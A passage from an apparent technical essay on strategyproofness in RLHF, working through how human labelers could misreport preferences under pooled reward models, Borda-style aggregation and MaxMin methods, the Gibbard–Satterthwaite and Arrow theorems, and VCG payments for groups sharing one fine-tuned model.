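| Value to labeler 1 according to the misreport (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Honest reports produce output a. Labeler 1 prefers b, and gets it by reporting the weights (1, −1), which amounts to pretending to dislike caution. Labeler 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and their true total utility falls from 1 to 3/4.

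Labeler 1 has to convey the false weights through choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler who values b at 1/4 more than a chooses b about 56 times in 100. A labeler with the false weights, who values b at 3/4 more, chooses it about 68 times. So on this pair, labeler 1 manipulates the result just by choosing b about twelve more times in 100. Because labeler 1 really does prefer b, a supervisor who looked at those choices one at a time would find nothing wrong.

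Methods that protect the worst-off labeler have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF picks the output whose lowest value to any labeler is highest. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same outputs and give labeler 2 the weights (1/2, 1/2), so that a is worth 1/2 to both labelers, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2. Honest reports again produce a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method switches to b. This lie raises the total value slightly, from 1 to 9/8, but it leaves labeler 2, whom the method was supposed to protect, with 3/8 instead of 1/2.

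The losses can be much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. In an example that fits their construction, ten labelers value only a first feature and an eleventh values only a second, all with a weight of 1. Output a scores 0.99 on the first feature and zero on the others. Output b scores 0.1 on the second feature and 0.995 on a third, which nobody values. Output a is therefore worth 9.9 to the group and b is worth 0.1. But if the eleventh labeler claims to value only the third feature, with a weight of 10, b appears to be worth 9.95 and wins. The group's welfare then falls from 9.9 to 0.1, all of which goes to the eleventh labeler.

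This depends on a method that lets one person claim feelings ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer instead pooled an equal number of comparisons from each labeler, the damage would be limited, because no labeler could cast more votes than they have comparisons. The most the eleventh labeler could do is choose b every time. The others would each choose a about 73 per cent of the time, so b would win only about 34 per cent of all the comparisons and a would still rank first.

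But it doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 from the first example each compare a with b a hundred times, and the developer pools the results. If both choose honestly, b wins about 94 of the 200 comparisons, so a gets the higher score. If labeler 1 chooses b twelve more times than is honest, b wins about 106 and gets the higher score instead.

### One reward model for everyone

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns from pooled feedback when labelers differ for reasons the data don't record, which they call hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose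 that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of customers and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Average utility would rise by 1.2 units, but an answer that mentions the grant would lose four out of five comparisons with one that doesn't.

A pooled reward model provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

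At the best-fitting scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same number of wins for each output as it actually had. An output with a higher score than another has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. Sorting outputs by score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves the same equivalence and notes that RLHF produces the output with the highest Borda count if nothing restrains the final stage of training.

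The Borda count is an old voting rule. With four candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and none to their last, so a candidate gets one point for each rival the voter ranks below it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that developers can end up using this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

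An example with three labelers and four outputs shows its weakness. Two labelers rank the outputs A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Points from | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two labelers who favour A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The third labeler, honestly (B, A, C, D) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three, honestly | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The third labeler, misreporting (B, C, D, A) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
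| All three, after the misreport | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third labeler moves A to the bottom of their ranking, B wins by 7 to 6. This takes only two false answers, choosing C over A and D over A. The third labeler truthfully chooses B over A, and A still wins that comparison by two votes to one.

Those two false answers work because, as Stanford University's chapter explains, a Borda result can depend on how many alternatives a voter places between two candidates as well as on their order. The third labeler actually ranks no outputs between B and A, but pretends to rank two there and so appears to care more about the difference. If the developer had asked only about A and B, the third labeler could not have done this.

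The two labelers who favour A can retaliate by reporting A, C, D, B. Then A and C tie for first place with 6 points each, even though all three labelers prefer both A and B to C. With two labelers on each side, C would win outright by 8 points to 6, and the model would learn to produce an output that no labeler actually prefers first or second.

Fleisig and colleagues expect public chatbot rankings to share this weakness, since they use the same formula. To exploit it there, a visitor must first work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. An RLHF labeler who cares about an answer's content can see that content directly, but must still guess which output is the main rival to their favourite, and a labeler who buries D by mistake in this example achieves nothing.

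Real training can depart from the Borda count. According to Stanford's chapter, developers may sample some kinds of output more often than others, or collect different comparisons from different groups of labelers. This changes which outputs win but gives labelers no new reason to be honest. For example, a labeler who knew that most comparisons involved long answers would have more chances to dishonestly rank a long one low.

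Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method identified where the two goals conflicted. This could help a developer find the questions on which labelers have most reason to misreport, but it would not distinguish faked disagreement from sincere disagreement.

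### When pooled training is strategyproof

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published what looks like the opposite result. They proved that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if three conditions hold:

- Everyone's utility is linear, meaning that they value a response by weighting and adding its features, as in the first example.
- The model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.
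- Labels are noiseless, meaning that labelers always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference.

Each question in their model has two possible responses. The trained model gives each response with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns from the two scores, so it gives a response that scores 0.4 higher than the other only about 60 per cent of the time.

Under the first two conditions, the pooled model gives every person the same utility on average as a lottery that, for each question, draws one labeler at random and uses that labeler's choice. A labeler's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then it decides the response, so labelers do best by choosing the response they prefer. If labels are also noiseless, this is what honest labelers do. When each labeler has the same chance of being drawn on every question, the lottery is a random dictatorship,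 a rule that draws one participant at random and does what that person wants.

The pooled model can replace the lottery because of the same property of the fit that produced the Borda count. The fitted scores may mispredict the vote on an individual question, but the errors cancel when we add up the features of all the responses, and a person with linear utility cares only about those sums.

The four outputs show this cancellation. Suppose the model meets all six pairs of A, B, C and D equally often, and the third labeler values B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0. After honest reports, the model chooses B over A 33 per cent of the time, in line with the votes. If the third labeler buries A, that figure rises to 61 per cent, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed, and the third labeler gains 0.28. But the two false answers also change the other scores, so the model now gives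 C instead of A 30 per cent of the time, C instead of B 22 per cent of the time, and D somewhat more often than before. The third labeler loses about 1.27 from these changes, which leaves them roughly 1 unit worse off over the six questions than if they had been honest.

### Which assumptions separate the results

The third labeler loses 1 unit by lying here, but gains 1 unit by lying under the Borda count, where the lie replaces A with B. The labelers, their preferences and their answers are the same in both cases. Both also have noiseless labels and linear utilities, since each output can count as its own feature. The only difference is how the developer uses the scores. Under the Borda count, the model always produces the top-scoring output, while here it produces outputs with the fitted probabilities.

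Wojtowicz and colleagues cite noise to explain why their result differs from that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. They argue that labelers can exaggerate the strength of a preference only when their choices are noisy, because noiseless choices convey only its direction. This is true within their model, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because the third labeler games the Borda count with noiseless choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume an AI model that always produces the output with the highest total, so a labeler can gain by changing which output wins when the totals are close.

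Chatbots fall somewhere between these two extremes. They choose among many responses with some randomness, and the final stage of training can widen or narrow the gaps between scores. Suppose a chatbot starts equally likely to produce A, B, C or D, and training then makes each output's probability follow its fitted score. If the third labeler buries A, their average utility falls slightly, from 2.33 to 2.30. If training doubles all the gaps between scores, the same lie raises it from 2.20 to 2.61. So a developer who trains harder towards high scores can turn a harmless method into one labelers can game, without changing anything the labelers see.

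Developers have good reasons to train that hard. If one labeler in ten prefers a response that explains how to build a bomb, a model that answers in proportion to the votes would give that response about one time in ten. A strategyproof method doesn't necessarily serve people well, either. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their model to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, and found that pooled RLHF left some of them worse off than choosing responses at random would have.

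The condition about questions is just as easy to break. If people only ever ask the finished model to choose between A and B, the third labeler benefits from lying, because the lie still raises B's share from 33 to 61 per cent and the losses on the other five pairs never arise. Developers often train on questions that differ from what users later ask. A labeler who can tell which training questions are unrealistic can lie on those without losing anything and still influence the answers to questions users do ask.

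When labels are noisy, labelers again have a reason to exaggerate, even if the model answers with the fitted probabilities. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 each make a hundred comparisons. If both choose honestly but noisily, the model produces b 47 per cent of the time. If labeler 1 chooses b all hundred times rather than 56, the figure rises to 69 per cent, and labeler 1 gains about 0.05 while labeler 2 loses about 0.11. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more exaggeration is always better for the labeler in this setting, so a labeler does best by choosing the response they prefer every time. Unlike burying a rival, this requires no knowledge of what anybody else wants.

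It seems strange to call that misreporting, since many developers would ask for this behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues judge honesty by a labeler's choice probabilities rather than by single choices, partly so that correcting random errors doesn't count as manipulation. But a labeler who exaggerates a slight preference may produce the same record as one who has thought carefully about it. A developer could avoid this problem by asking everyone to choose the better response however small the difference, which would bring the data closer to the noiseless case.

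Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a limit on how far noisy pooled training can depart from the strategyproof lottery. The limit depends on the hardest question, where some labeler has the smallest gap between the two responses, and it shrinks exponentially as that gap grows. If every labeler has a gap of at least 3 on every question, the departure is at most 5 per cent of the average difference in features between responses. If some questions are as close as a and b are for labeler 1, with a gap of 1/4, the limit can be as high as 78 per cent, which guarantees very little.

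Linear utility is harder to check. It fails if people care about the pattern of a model's answers as well as each answer separately. An office worker might accept an assistant that always asks before sending an email, or one that never does, but hate one that asks half the time. Errors that cancel for a person with linear utility would not cancel for this worker. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate if training changes the model's internal features, or if those features omit something people care about.

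The result also requires that a labeler's weight not depend on their answers. Many ordinary quality checks violate this. If a developer drops labelers who disagree too often with the majority, a labeler with unusual views has a reason to vote with the majority on questions they don't care about, so that they can still vote on the ones they do.

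## Is there any rule that people cannot game?

Averaging, the Borda count and several newer ways of combining labelers' preferences all reward some misreports. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, without payments or chance, every strategyproof rule either lets one person decide or is limited to two outcomes. A developer who wants a strategyproof rule could let one labeler decide everything, or could train two versions of a model and let the labelers choose between them by majority vote. The majority vote is strategyproof because a false report can only help the version that the labeler likes less.

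### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem is about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings of the alternatives. It makes four assumptions:

- At least three alternatives can win. For each of them, some combination of rankings makes the rule choose it.
- People may have any ranking of the alternatives, and may report any ranking.
- The rule never draws lots.
- Nobody pays or receives money.

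Under these assumptions, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite of the alternatives that can win. Every other rule is manipulable, meaning that in at least one situation someone could gain by misreporting their preferences. This result does not establish how common such situations are.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this result from a more general theorem about games. The theorem also applies to rules that use inputs other than rankings, so a developer can't avoid the problem by collecting scores from 0 to 10 or a series of comparisons.

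Two labelers and three outputs, A, B and C, are enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose that a rule is strategyproof and that each output can win. Then a winning output must still win after a labeler changes their ranking, as long as no output moves from below the winner to above it. To see why, suppose A wins and such a change makes B win instead. The labeler's old ranking must have put A above B, or they could have gained by reporting the new one. The new ranking therefore also puts A above B, so a labeler who truly held it could gain by reporting the old one, which a strategyproof rule does not allow.

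It follows that an output wins whenever both labelers rank it first, because we can start from rankings that make it win and move it to the top of both. C also can't win if both labelers prefer B to C. If C did win, it would still win after both labelers moved B to the top, but B would have to win then because both rank it first.

Now let labeler 1 rank the outputs A, B, C and labeler 2 rank them B, A, C. C can't win, so suppose that A does. (If B wins, swap the labelers' roles.) If labeler 2 reports B, C, A instead, C still can't win. B can't win either, because labeler 2 would then gain by misreporting. So A wins even though labeler 2 ranks it last, and no change by labeler 2 can make it lose. A therefore wins whenever labeler 1 ranks it first.

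This power extends to the other outputs. Suppose labeler 1 ranks C, A, B and labeler 2 ranks B, C, A. A can't win because both prefer C. B can't win because labeler 1 could put A first and get A, which they prefer to B. So C wins, and it still wins if labeler 1 swaps A and B. Here labeler 1 gets C over labeler 2's first choice, B, just as they got A over B before, and the same argument shows that C wins whenever labeler 1 ranks it first. Similar steps work for B, so labeler 1 is a dictator. Longer proofs cover any number of people and alternatives.

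A developer who limits the vote to two outcomes avoids making any one voter a dictator, but gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the two outcomes. Letting the labelers choose the pair doesn't help. If their reports could put any of three model versions on the final ballot and make it win, the whole procedure would have three possible outcomes and the theorem would apply.

### How Arrow's theorem differs

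Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem of 1951 is about consistency rather than honesty. It applies to rules that combine people's rankings of at least three alternatives into a group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that puts A above B whenever everyone does, and that orders A and B using only people's preferences between those two. He proved that only a dictatorship satisfies both requirements for every combination of rankings.

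The Borda count shows the difference. In the earlier example with four outputs, two labelers put A first, the third puts B first, and A wins. If the third labeler moves A from second place to last, B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. By Arrow's standard this is a fault even if the third labeler sincerely thinks A is the worst output, whereas Gibbard and Satterthwaite were concerned with a labeler who only pretends to think so.

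A rule can be easy to game even if Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it. If people score each output from 0 to 10 and the highest average wins, nobody's score for C can affect the order of A and B. But people can still exaggerate their scores, as the five people with the strictness setting did.

### Rules that draw lots

The original theorem does not cover rules that use chance, and a lottery might weaken the incentive to lie without giving anyone too much power. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gave three examples of strategyproof lotteries that he called unattractive. The first draws one ballot at random and chooses its top-ranked alternative, which is a random dictatorship. The second draws two alternatives at random and uses everyone's ballots to decide between them by majority. The third flips a coin to choose between the first two methods.

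He then proved that every strategyproof lottery over ranked ballots is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of rules that are each either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule uses only one person's ballot, and a duple rule can choose only between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the lottery must never pick one that everyone ranks below some other alternative, it must be a mixture of dictatorships.

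Even a random dictatorship can miss a good compromise. Suppose labeler 1 values output A at 10, C at 9 and B at 0, while labeler 2 values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. A random dictatorship gives each of them an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 5 on average, but both would prefer to get C for certain. Gibbard showed that if a lottery must never leave everyone worse off than some other lottery would, only an outright dictatorship is strategyproof.

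These results use a demanding definition of honesty. A ranking of A, B, C doesn't reveal whether someone would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh point out that utilities of 3, 2 and 0 favour B, while utilities of 3, 1 and 0 favour the gamble. Gibbard required honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a person's ranking. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) explores a weaker requirement, that honesty be best only for people whose utilities belong to a chosen set.

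The theorem on lotteries also assumes that nobody is indifferent between alternatives. Without this assumption, a rule could choose one person's favourite and, if several alternatives tie for favourite, let a second person, whom Gibbard called the "prime henchman", choose among them. This rule is strategyproof and lets two people influence the result, but it becomes a dictatorship whenever the first person has a single favourite.

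### From voting to RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these theorems to RLHF by turning any strategyproof training method into a strategyproof voting rule. They start with a vote among k people over a set of alternatives. Each voter becomes a labeler, and each alternative becomes a possible response to a single prompt. Every response has its own feature, so a labeler's weights are the values they place on the responses. A labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. The winner of the vote is the response the trained model gives.

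If no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences to a training method, then no voter can gain by misreporting in the corresponding voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the method must either always follow one labeler's preferences or choose between only two responses, and both can lead to bad results.

Suppose the method always produces the favourite response of labeler 1, one of k labelers. That response is worth almost nothing to the others, who all share another favourite, labeler 1's second choice. Labeler 1's favourite has an average value of about 1/k, while the other response would have averaged almost 1, so the loss in social welfare is about 1 − 1/k, or (k − 1)/k.

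If the method is limited to two responses, the loss can be almost 1, because everyone may agree that both are among the worst available. This step needs at least four responses, not at least four labelers as the published proof states. The number of labelers makes no difference here because they all have the same preferences.

In the worst case, any strategyproof training method has a loss of at least (k − 1)/k and achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. More data can't improve either bound, because both hold even when the method has exact information about what each labeler reports.

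Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bounds to methods that use chance by citing a version of the lottery theorem that isn't restricted to ranked ballots, from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). In their example, each labeler has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice and value it almost as highly. A random dictatorship always produces somebody's favourite and never the shared second choice, so its average value is 1/k. Duple rules don't help much, because with enough possible responses, a lottery over pairs will rarely include the shared second choice.

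Their proof sketch states the theorem for rules without chance much as Gibbard did, but their version for lotteries is slightly wrong. They write that a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorial and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule, not just dictatorial ones. For example, a rule could draw a labeler at random and then flip a coin between that labeler's first and second choices. The labeler does best by naming their true top two, so the rule is strategyproof, but with four or more responses it isn't a mixture of dictatorial and duple rules. With ten labelers, it would average about 0.55 in their example rather than 0.1, because half the time it would choose the response that everyone likes.

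The bounds still hold despite this mistake, but showing this takes a harder example. We can give each labeler a long list of near-favourites that nobody else wants, and put the shared compromise at a random place on every list. A rule that uses only one labeler's preferences will then seldom choose the compromise, and with ten labelers the average value falls back towards 0.1.

### What the bounds mean for two labelers and for ten

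A strategyproof method has a worst-case loss of at least 1/2 with two labelers and at least 9/10 with ten, so with ten it may achieve only a tenth of the possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues write in their abstract that any such method "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy", where k is the number of labelers, but the theorem shows only that some set of preferences makes it perform that badly.

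The table shows how a random dictatorship performs in several situations. Everyone values their favourite response at 1 and every other response at 0, except for the compromises listed.

| Labelers and their preferences | Average value under random dictatorship | Best possible average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two labelers with different favourites and no compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two labelers with different favourites and a compromise worth 0.99 to both | 0.5 | 0.99 |
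| Ten labelers, nine of whom share a favourite | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Ten labelers with different favourites and a compromise worth 0.5 to all | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten labelers with different favourites and a compromise worth 0.99 to all | 0.1 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the two labelers want opposite things, but no rule could do better on average, so disagreement alone doesn't cause the loss. The large losses occur when people have different favourites but would all be nearly as happy with the same alternative. This may be quite common for chatbots, which can produce a huge number of responses, many somewhere between what two people want.

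A random dictatorship also can't do worse than the bound if no response has negative value to anyone. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, so each can expect at least 1/k of the value they would get from the best response for the group.

Whether a developer should accept this drawback depends on how often people would lie. Pessimistic Social Welfare, the method from the last section that adds up labelers' estimated values, finds the best response if everyone is honest, but one liar can destroy almost all the welfare. A random dictatorship misses the compromise in the last row of the table even when all ten labelers are honest. For paid labelers with little stake in the result, I would rather use Pessimistic Social Welfare, even though it can be gamed.

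### Ranking the alternatives instead of choosing one

A ranking contains more information than a single winner, so it might be easier to satisfy everybody with a rule that produces a ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) tests this. Its examples include hiring committees and recommender systems that have to combine several people's rankings.

To define honesty here, we need to know which of two group rankings a person prefers. Lederer assumes that people want the group ranking to be as close as possible to their own, measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports, and it is strategyproof with up to three alternatives if it breaks ties suitably.

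People can game the Kemeny rule once there are four alternatives. In one of Lederer's examples, five people report the rankings ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the rule returns DABC. The fourth person disagrees with this result on four of the six pairs of alternatives. If they swap their top two and report CBDA, the rule returns CDAB, which differs from their true ranking on only three pairs.

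Lederer proved that no strategyproof rule can treat all voters alike and also respect every unanimous preference between two alternatives. The theorem covers five or more alternatives with an even number of voters, and four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four, though the abstract states the result for four or more alternatives. With four alternatives and three or five voters, a computer search found rules that meet all the requirements. A rule that doesn't treat voters alike can also be strategyproof without being a full dictatorship.

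A computer produced most of the proof. For two voters and five alternatives, Lederer encoded the requirements as a logical formula with 227,880 variables, and a program showed in less than a minute that no assignment of values to those variables could satisfy it. The shortest human-readable version is more than 20 pages long, so he also used Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to verify the whole theorem.

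He then asked how much people could gain by lying, counting the pairs of alternatives on which the result agrees with a person's true ranking. With ten alternatives, a lie under the Kemeny rule can multiply that number by at least 35 in the worst case. Under the Borda count and similar scoring rules, the increase has no limit, because someone whose honest report gets them no agreement can get some by lying. The best rule he found, Minimal Compromise, orders alternatives by the worst position that anyone gives them and limits the increase to a factor of eight.

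### Does it help if lying is hard to work out?

A rule that people can game in theory might still be safe if nobody can work out how. Since 1989, computer scientists have studied how much computation it takes to find a successful misreport when the other votes are known. For some rules the problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot.

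The Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, offers much less protection. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple procedure in which a single manipulator ranks their preferred winner first, then fills each further place with any alternative that doesn't stop that winner from winning. In the example with four outputs, the third labeler puts B first. A would win if placed second, so C goes there instead. A would tie with B if placed third, so D goes third and A last, which is the misreport that made B win. But for two manipulators working together, finding the best pair of false ballots is NP-hard.

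NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, which manipulators may seldom encounter. Conitzer and Walsh report that one algorithm for the single transferable vote could often find manipulations quickly, even with hundreds of alternatives. When there are only a few alternatives, manipulators don't need a clever algorithm. Four outputs have just 24 possible rankings, so a labeler could try them all.

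Lack of information may be a bigger obstacle to manipulation than lack of computing power, because the usual analysis assumes that the manipulator knows everyone else's vote. But neither obstacle stops everyone equally. Conitzer and Walsh worry that less informed voters end up casting less effective votes, and a rule that only people with good software can game would similarly weaken the votes of people without it.

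There is still an argument for using rules that are hard, but not impossible, to game. Conitzer and Walsh cite a proof that, in some settings, a rule that isn't strategyproof does at least as well as any that is, and does strictly better when people can't compute their best lies.

### Which assumptions can be given up

Allowing lotteries helps little, but the theorems have other assumptions that a designer can relax. Fickinger and colleagues found one when they applied Gibbard's results to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. Their version holds when people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards. It no longer applies if giving a false demonstration is burdensome enough.

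| Assumption | What a designer could do instead | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No payments | Charge people for the effect of their reports on others | People must be able to pay, and those with more money may count for more |
| Unrestricted preferences | Use a median rule where everyone wants a setting as close as possible to their ideal | The guarantee fails for people whose preferences have a different shape |
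| Exact honesty | Accept a rule under which lying gains little | Some people can still gain, and keeping the gain small may take a lot of data |
| Costless lying | Learn from choices whose results people have to live with | While people are teaching the system, it serves each of them in turn rather than the group |

A designer can't make people's preferences fit the second row by rejecting reports that don't fit it. Conitzer and Walsh observe that people whose preferences don't fit would then have to misreport them to vote at all.

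## Can payments make honesty the best policy?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that no money changes hands. A mechanism that can charge people can choose the outcome with the highest total value, give everyone a say, and still be strategyproof. It does this by charging each participant for the loss that their presence causes the others. This charge is called the VCG payment, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, whose mechanisms Novikov dates to 1961–1973.

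Suppose three departments share an AI assistant and have to choose one of three versions. Each department reports what each version would be worth to it in dollars a month.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Quick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Support | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 120 | 90 |

The balanced version wins. Without Legal, Sales and Support would have chosen the quick version, which is worth a combined 90 to them. The balanced version is worth 70 to them, so Legal pays the difference of 20. Sales and Support pay nothing, because the balanced version would still have won if either one had been absent.

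Sales prefers the quick version and could get it by reporting a value of 110 dollars for it. But Legal and Support would then get a total of 20 dollars instead of the 90 they get from the balanced version, so Sales would owe the 70-dollar difference for an improvement worth 40 dollars to it.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Once we subtract the payment, a participant's utility is

(own value of the outcome) + (others' reported value of the outcome) − (the most the others could have had without this participant).

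The participant's report cannot change the last term. The other two add up to the group's total value, counting this participant's true preferences. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total, so an honest report leads it to maximise the participant's own payoff, whatever the others report. Vickrey's auction is a special case. The person who bid 6 for an hour of the assistant's time pays 4 because, without them, the hour would have gone to someone who valued it at 4.

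### Groups that share one fine-tuned model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this payment to RLHF. In the paper's setting, a provider trains one language model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city, because a separate model for each would cost too much. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. Training then maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point.

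The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The groups' rewards also have a common scale. In one version of the model, every group's favourite response scores 1 and nothing scores below 0, so no group can claim feelings ten times as strong as another's, though it could still exaggerate how many members it has.

A small case shows the payment at work. Two groups of one member each share a model that can give response A or response B, and the starting model gives each half the time. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.4, while group 2 values A at 0.2 and B at 1. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best model gives each response with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(total reward). The totals are 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, so the chance of A is

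exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(1.4)) = 0.45,

and the model is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.670 to group 1.

If group 1 pretends that B is worth nothing to it, the totals become 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B. The chance of A rises to 55 per cent, and the model's true value to group 1 rises to 0.730. To work out what group 1 owes, the provider also has to find the model it would have trained for group 2 alone, which would give A only 31 per cent of the time.

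| | Without group 1 | Group 1 reports (1, 0.4) | Group 1 reports (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of A | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Value to group 2 | 0.752 | 0.640 | 0.560 |
| Divergence penalty | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Value to group 2 minus penalty | 0.678 | 0.635 | 0.555 |
| Group 1's payment | | 0.043 | 0.123 |
| True value to group 1 | | 0.670 | 0.730 |
| Group 1's net utility | | 0.627 | 0.607 |

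Lying increases what group 1 gets from the model by 0.060 but increases its payment by 0.080, so group 1 does better by being honest. Its honest payment is group 2's loss of 0.112 minus a reduction of 0.069 in the penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. The penalty falls because a compromise between the groups keeps the model closer to that point. By the same calculation, group 2 pays 0.079.

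### What Sun and colleagues proved and tested

Sun and colleagues first show that this kind of training needs payments. Suppose a group prefers some responses to others but sees at least a little value in all of them. Without payments, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, as group 1 did, whatever the other groups report. A group that values some response at zero can't use that lie, but they give a condition under which some other misreport works and argue that this condition almost always holds.

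With the payments, no group can gain by misreporting its rewards or its size, whatever the other groups report. No honest group pays more than the model is worth to it, and the provider never has to pay a group.

The payment is also provably nearly unique when the penalty is the KL divergence. Any other payment rule that makes honesty dominant differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The provider can add a flat fee or give a rebate, but it can't lower the charge for additional influence. If it never wants to pay a group, it must charge at least the VCG amount.

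The paper's last theorem allows for errors, since a provider may train on a reward function that differs slightly from the one a group meant to report. If the error never exceeds ε for any response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε in total by misreporting its rewards. This makes the mechanism approximately strategyproof, but the bound is of little use unless ε is very small. In the worked case, group 1 gained only 0.060 by lying when there were no payments, and the bound already allows a gain that large when the error is 0.03. Keeping the error below 0.03 for every possible response is hard.

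The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one task, group 1 wanted a harmless assistant and group 2 a funny one. In the other, the groups disagreed about whether a summary should be faithful above all or good in general. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. Group 1 tried two lies: exaggerating its size and subtracting some of the other group's preferences from its own. Both could make the finished model more valuable to group 1, but they also raised the payments, and honesty gave the highest net utility in every setting.

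In one simulation, three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. When the first group claimed to be twice its real size, the model's value to it rose from 1.05 to 3.54, but its net utility fell from 0.43 to −1.83.

These experiments are better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. They show that simple lies would benefit the liar with real reward models, which the theory alone could not establish. There was little doubt that the payments would remove this gain, because the researchers computed the best model exactly from a fixed list of candidates, and the proof covers that case. No people took part, so we don't know whether real departments would understand the payments well enough to trust them.

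### What the payments cost to compute

To charge each group for its influence, the provider has to know what it would have trained without that group. Ten departments therefore need eleven training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can look for the best alternative among the intermediate versions it saved during the main run. This needs no extra training and never produces a negative payment, but the saved versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer certain to be best.
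- It can run the extra training without each group but stop early. Honesty stays dominant, but a half-trained model may serve the other groups worse than the final one does, and the provider would then owe the group money.

The VCG payment also works only for training that adds up people's rewards. Its formula uses the part of the objective that belongs to everyone else, and MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off labeler, has no such separate part. Neither does Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Some other payment might make these methods strategyproof, but Sun and colleagues leave that question open.

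VCG payments can also reward lying when training misses the best model, as it usually does. Suppose the three departments' operator saves time by comparing only the two versions with the highest reports from any single department, the quick version (70, from Sales) and the cautious one (60, from Legal). The quick version wins and Legal gets nothing. If Legal reports that the balanced version is worth 80 to it, when the true value is 50, the operator considers that version and chooses it. Legal then pays 20 for something worth 50, so it gains 30 by lying.

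The operator can avoid this by fixing a list of candidate outcomes before anyone reports their preferences, then finding the exact optimum on that list. The proof for the VCG payment still holds because it doesn't require the list to include every possible outcome.

### Advertisers who bid on a chatbot's words

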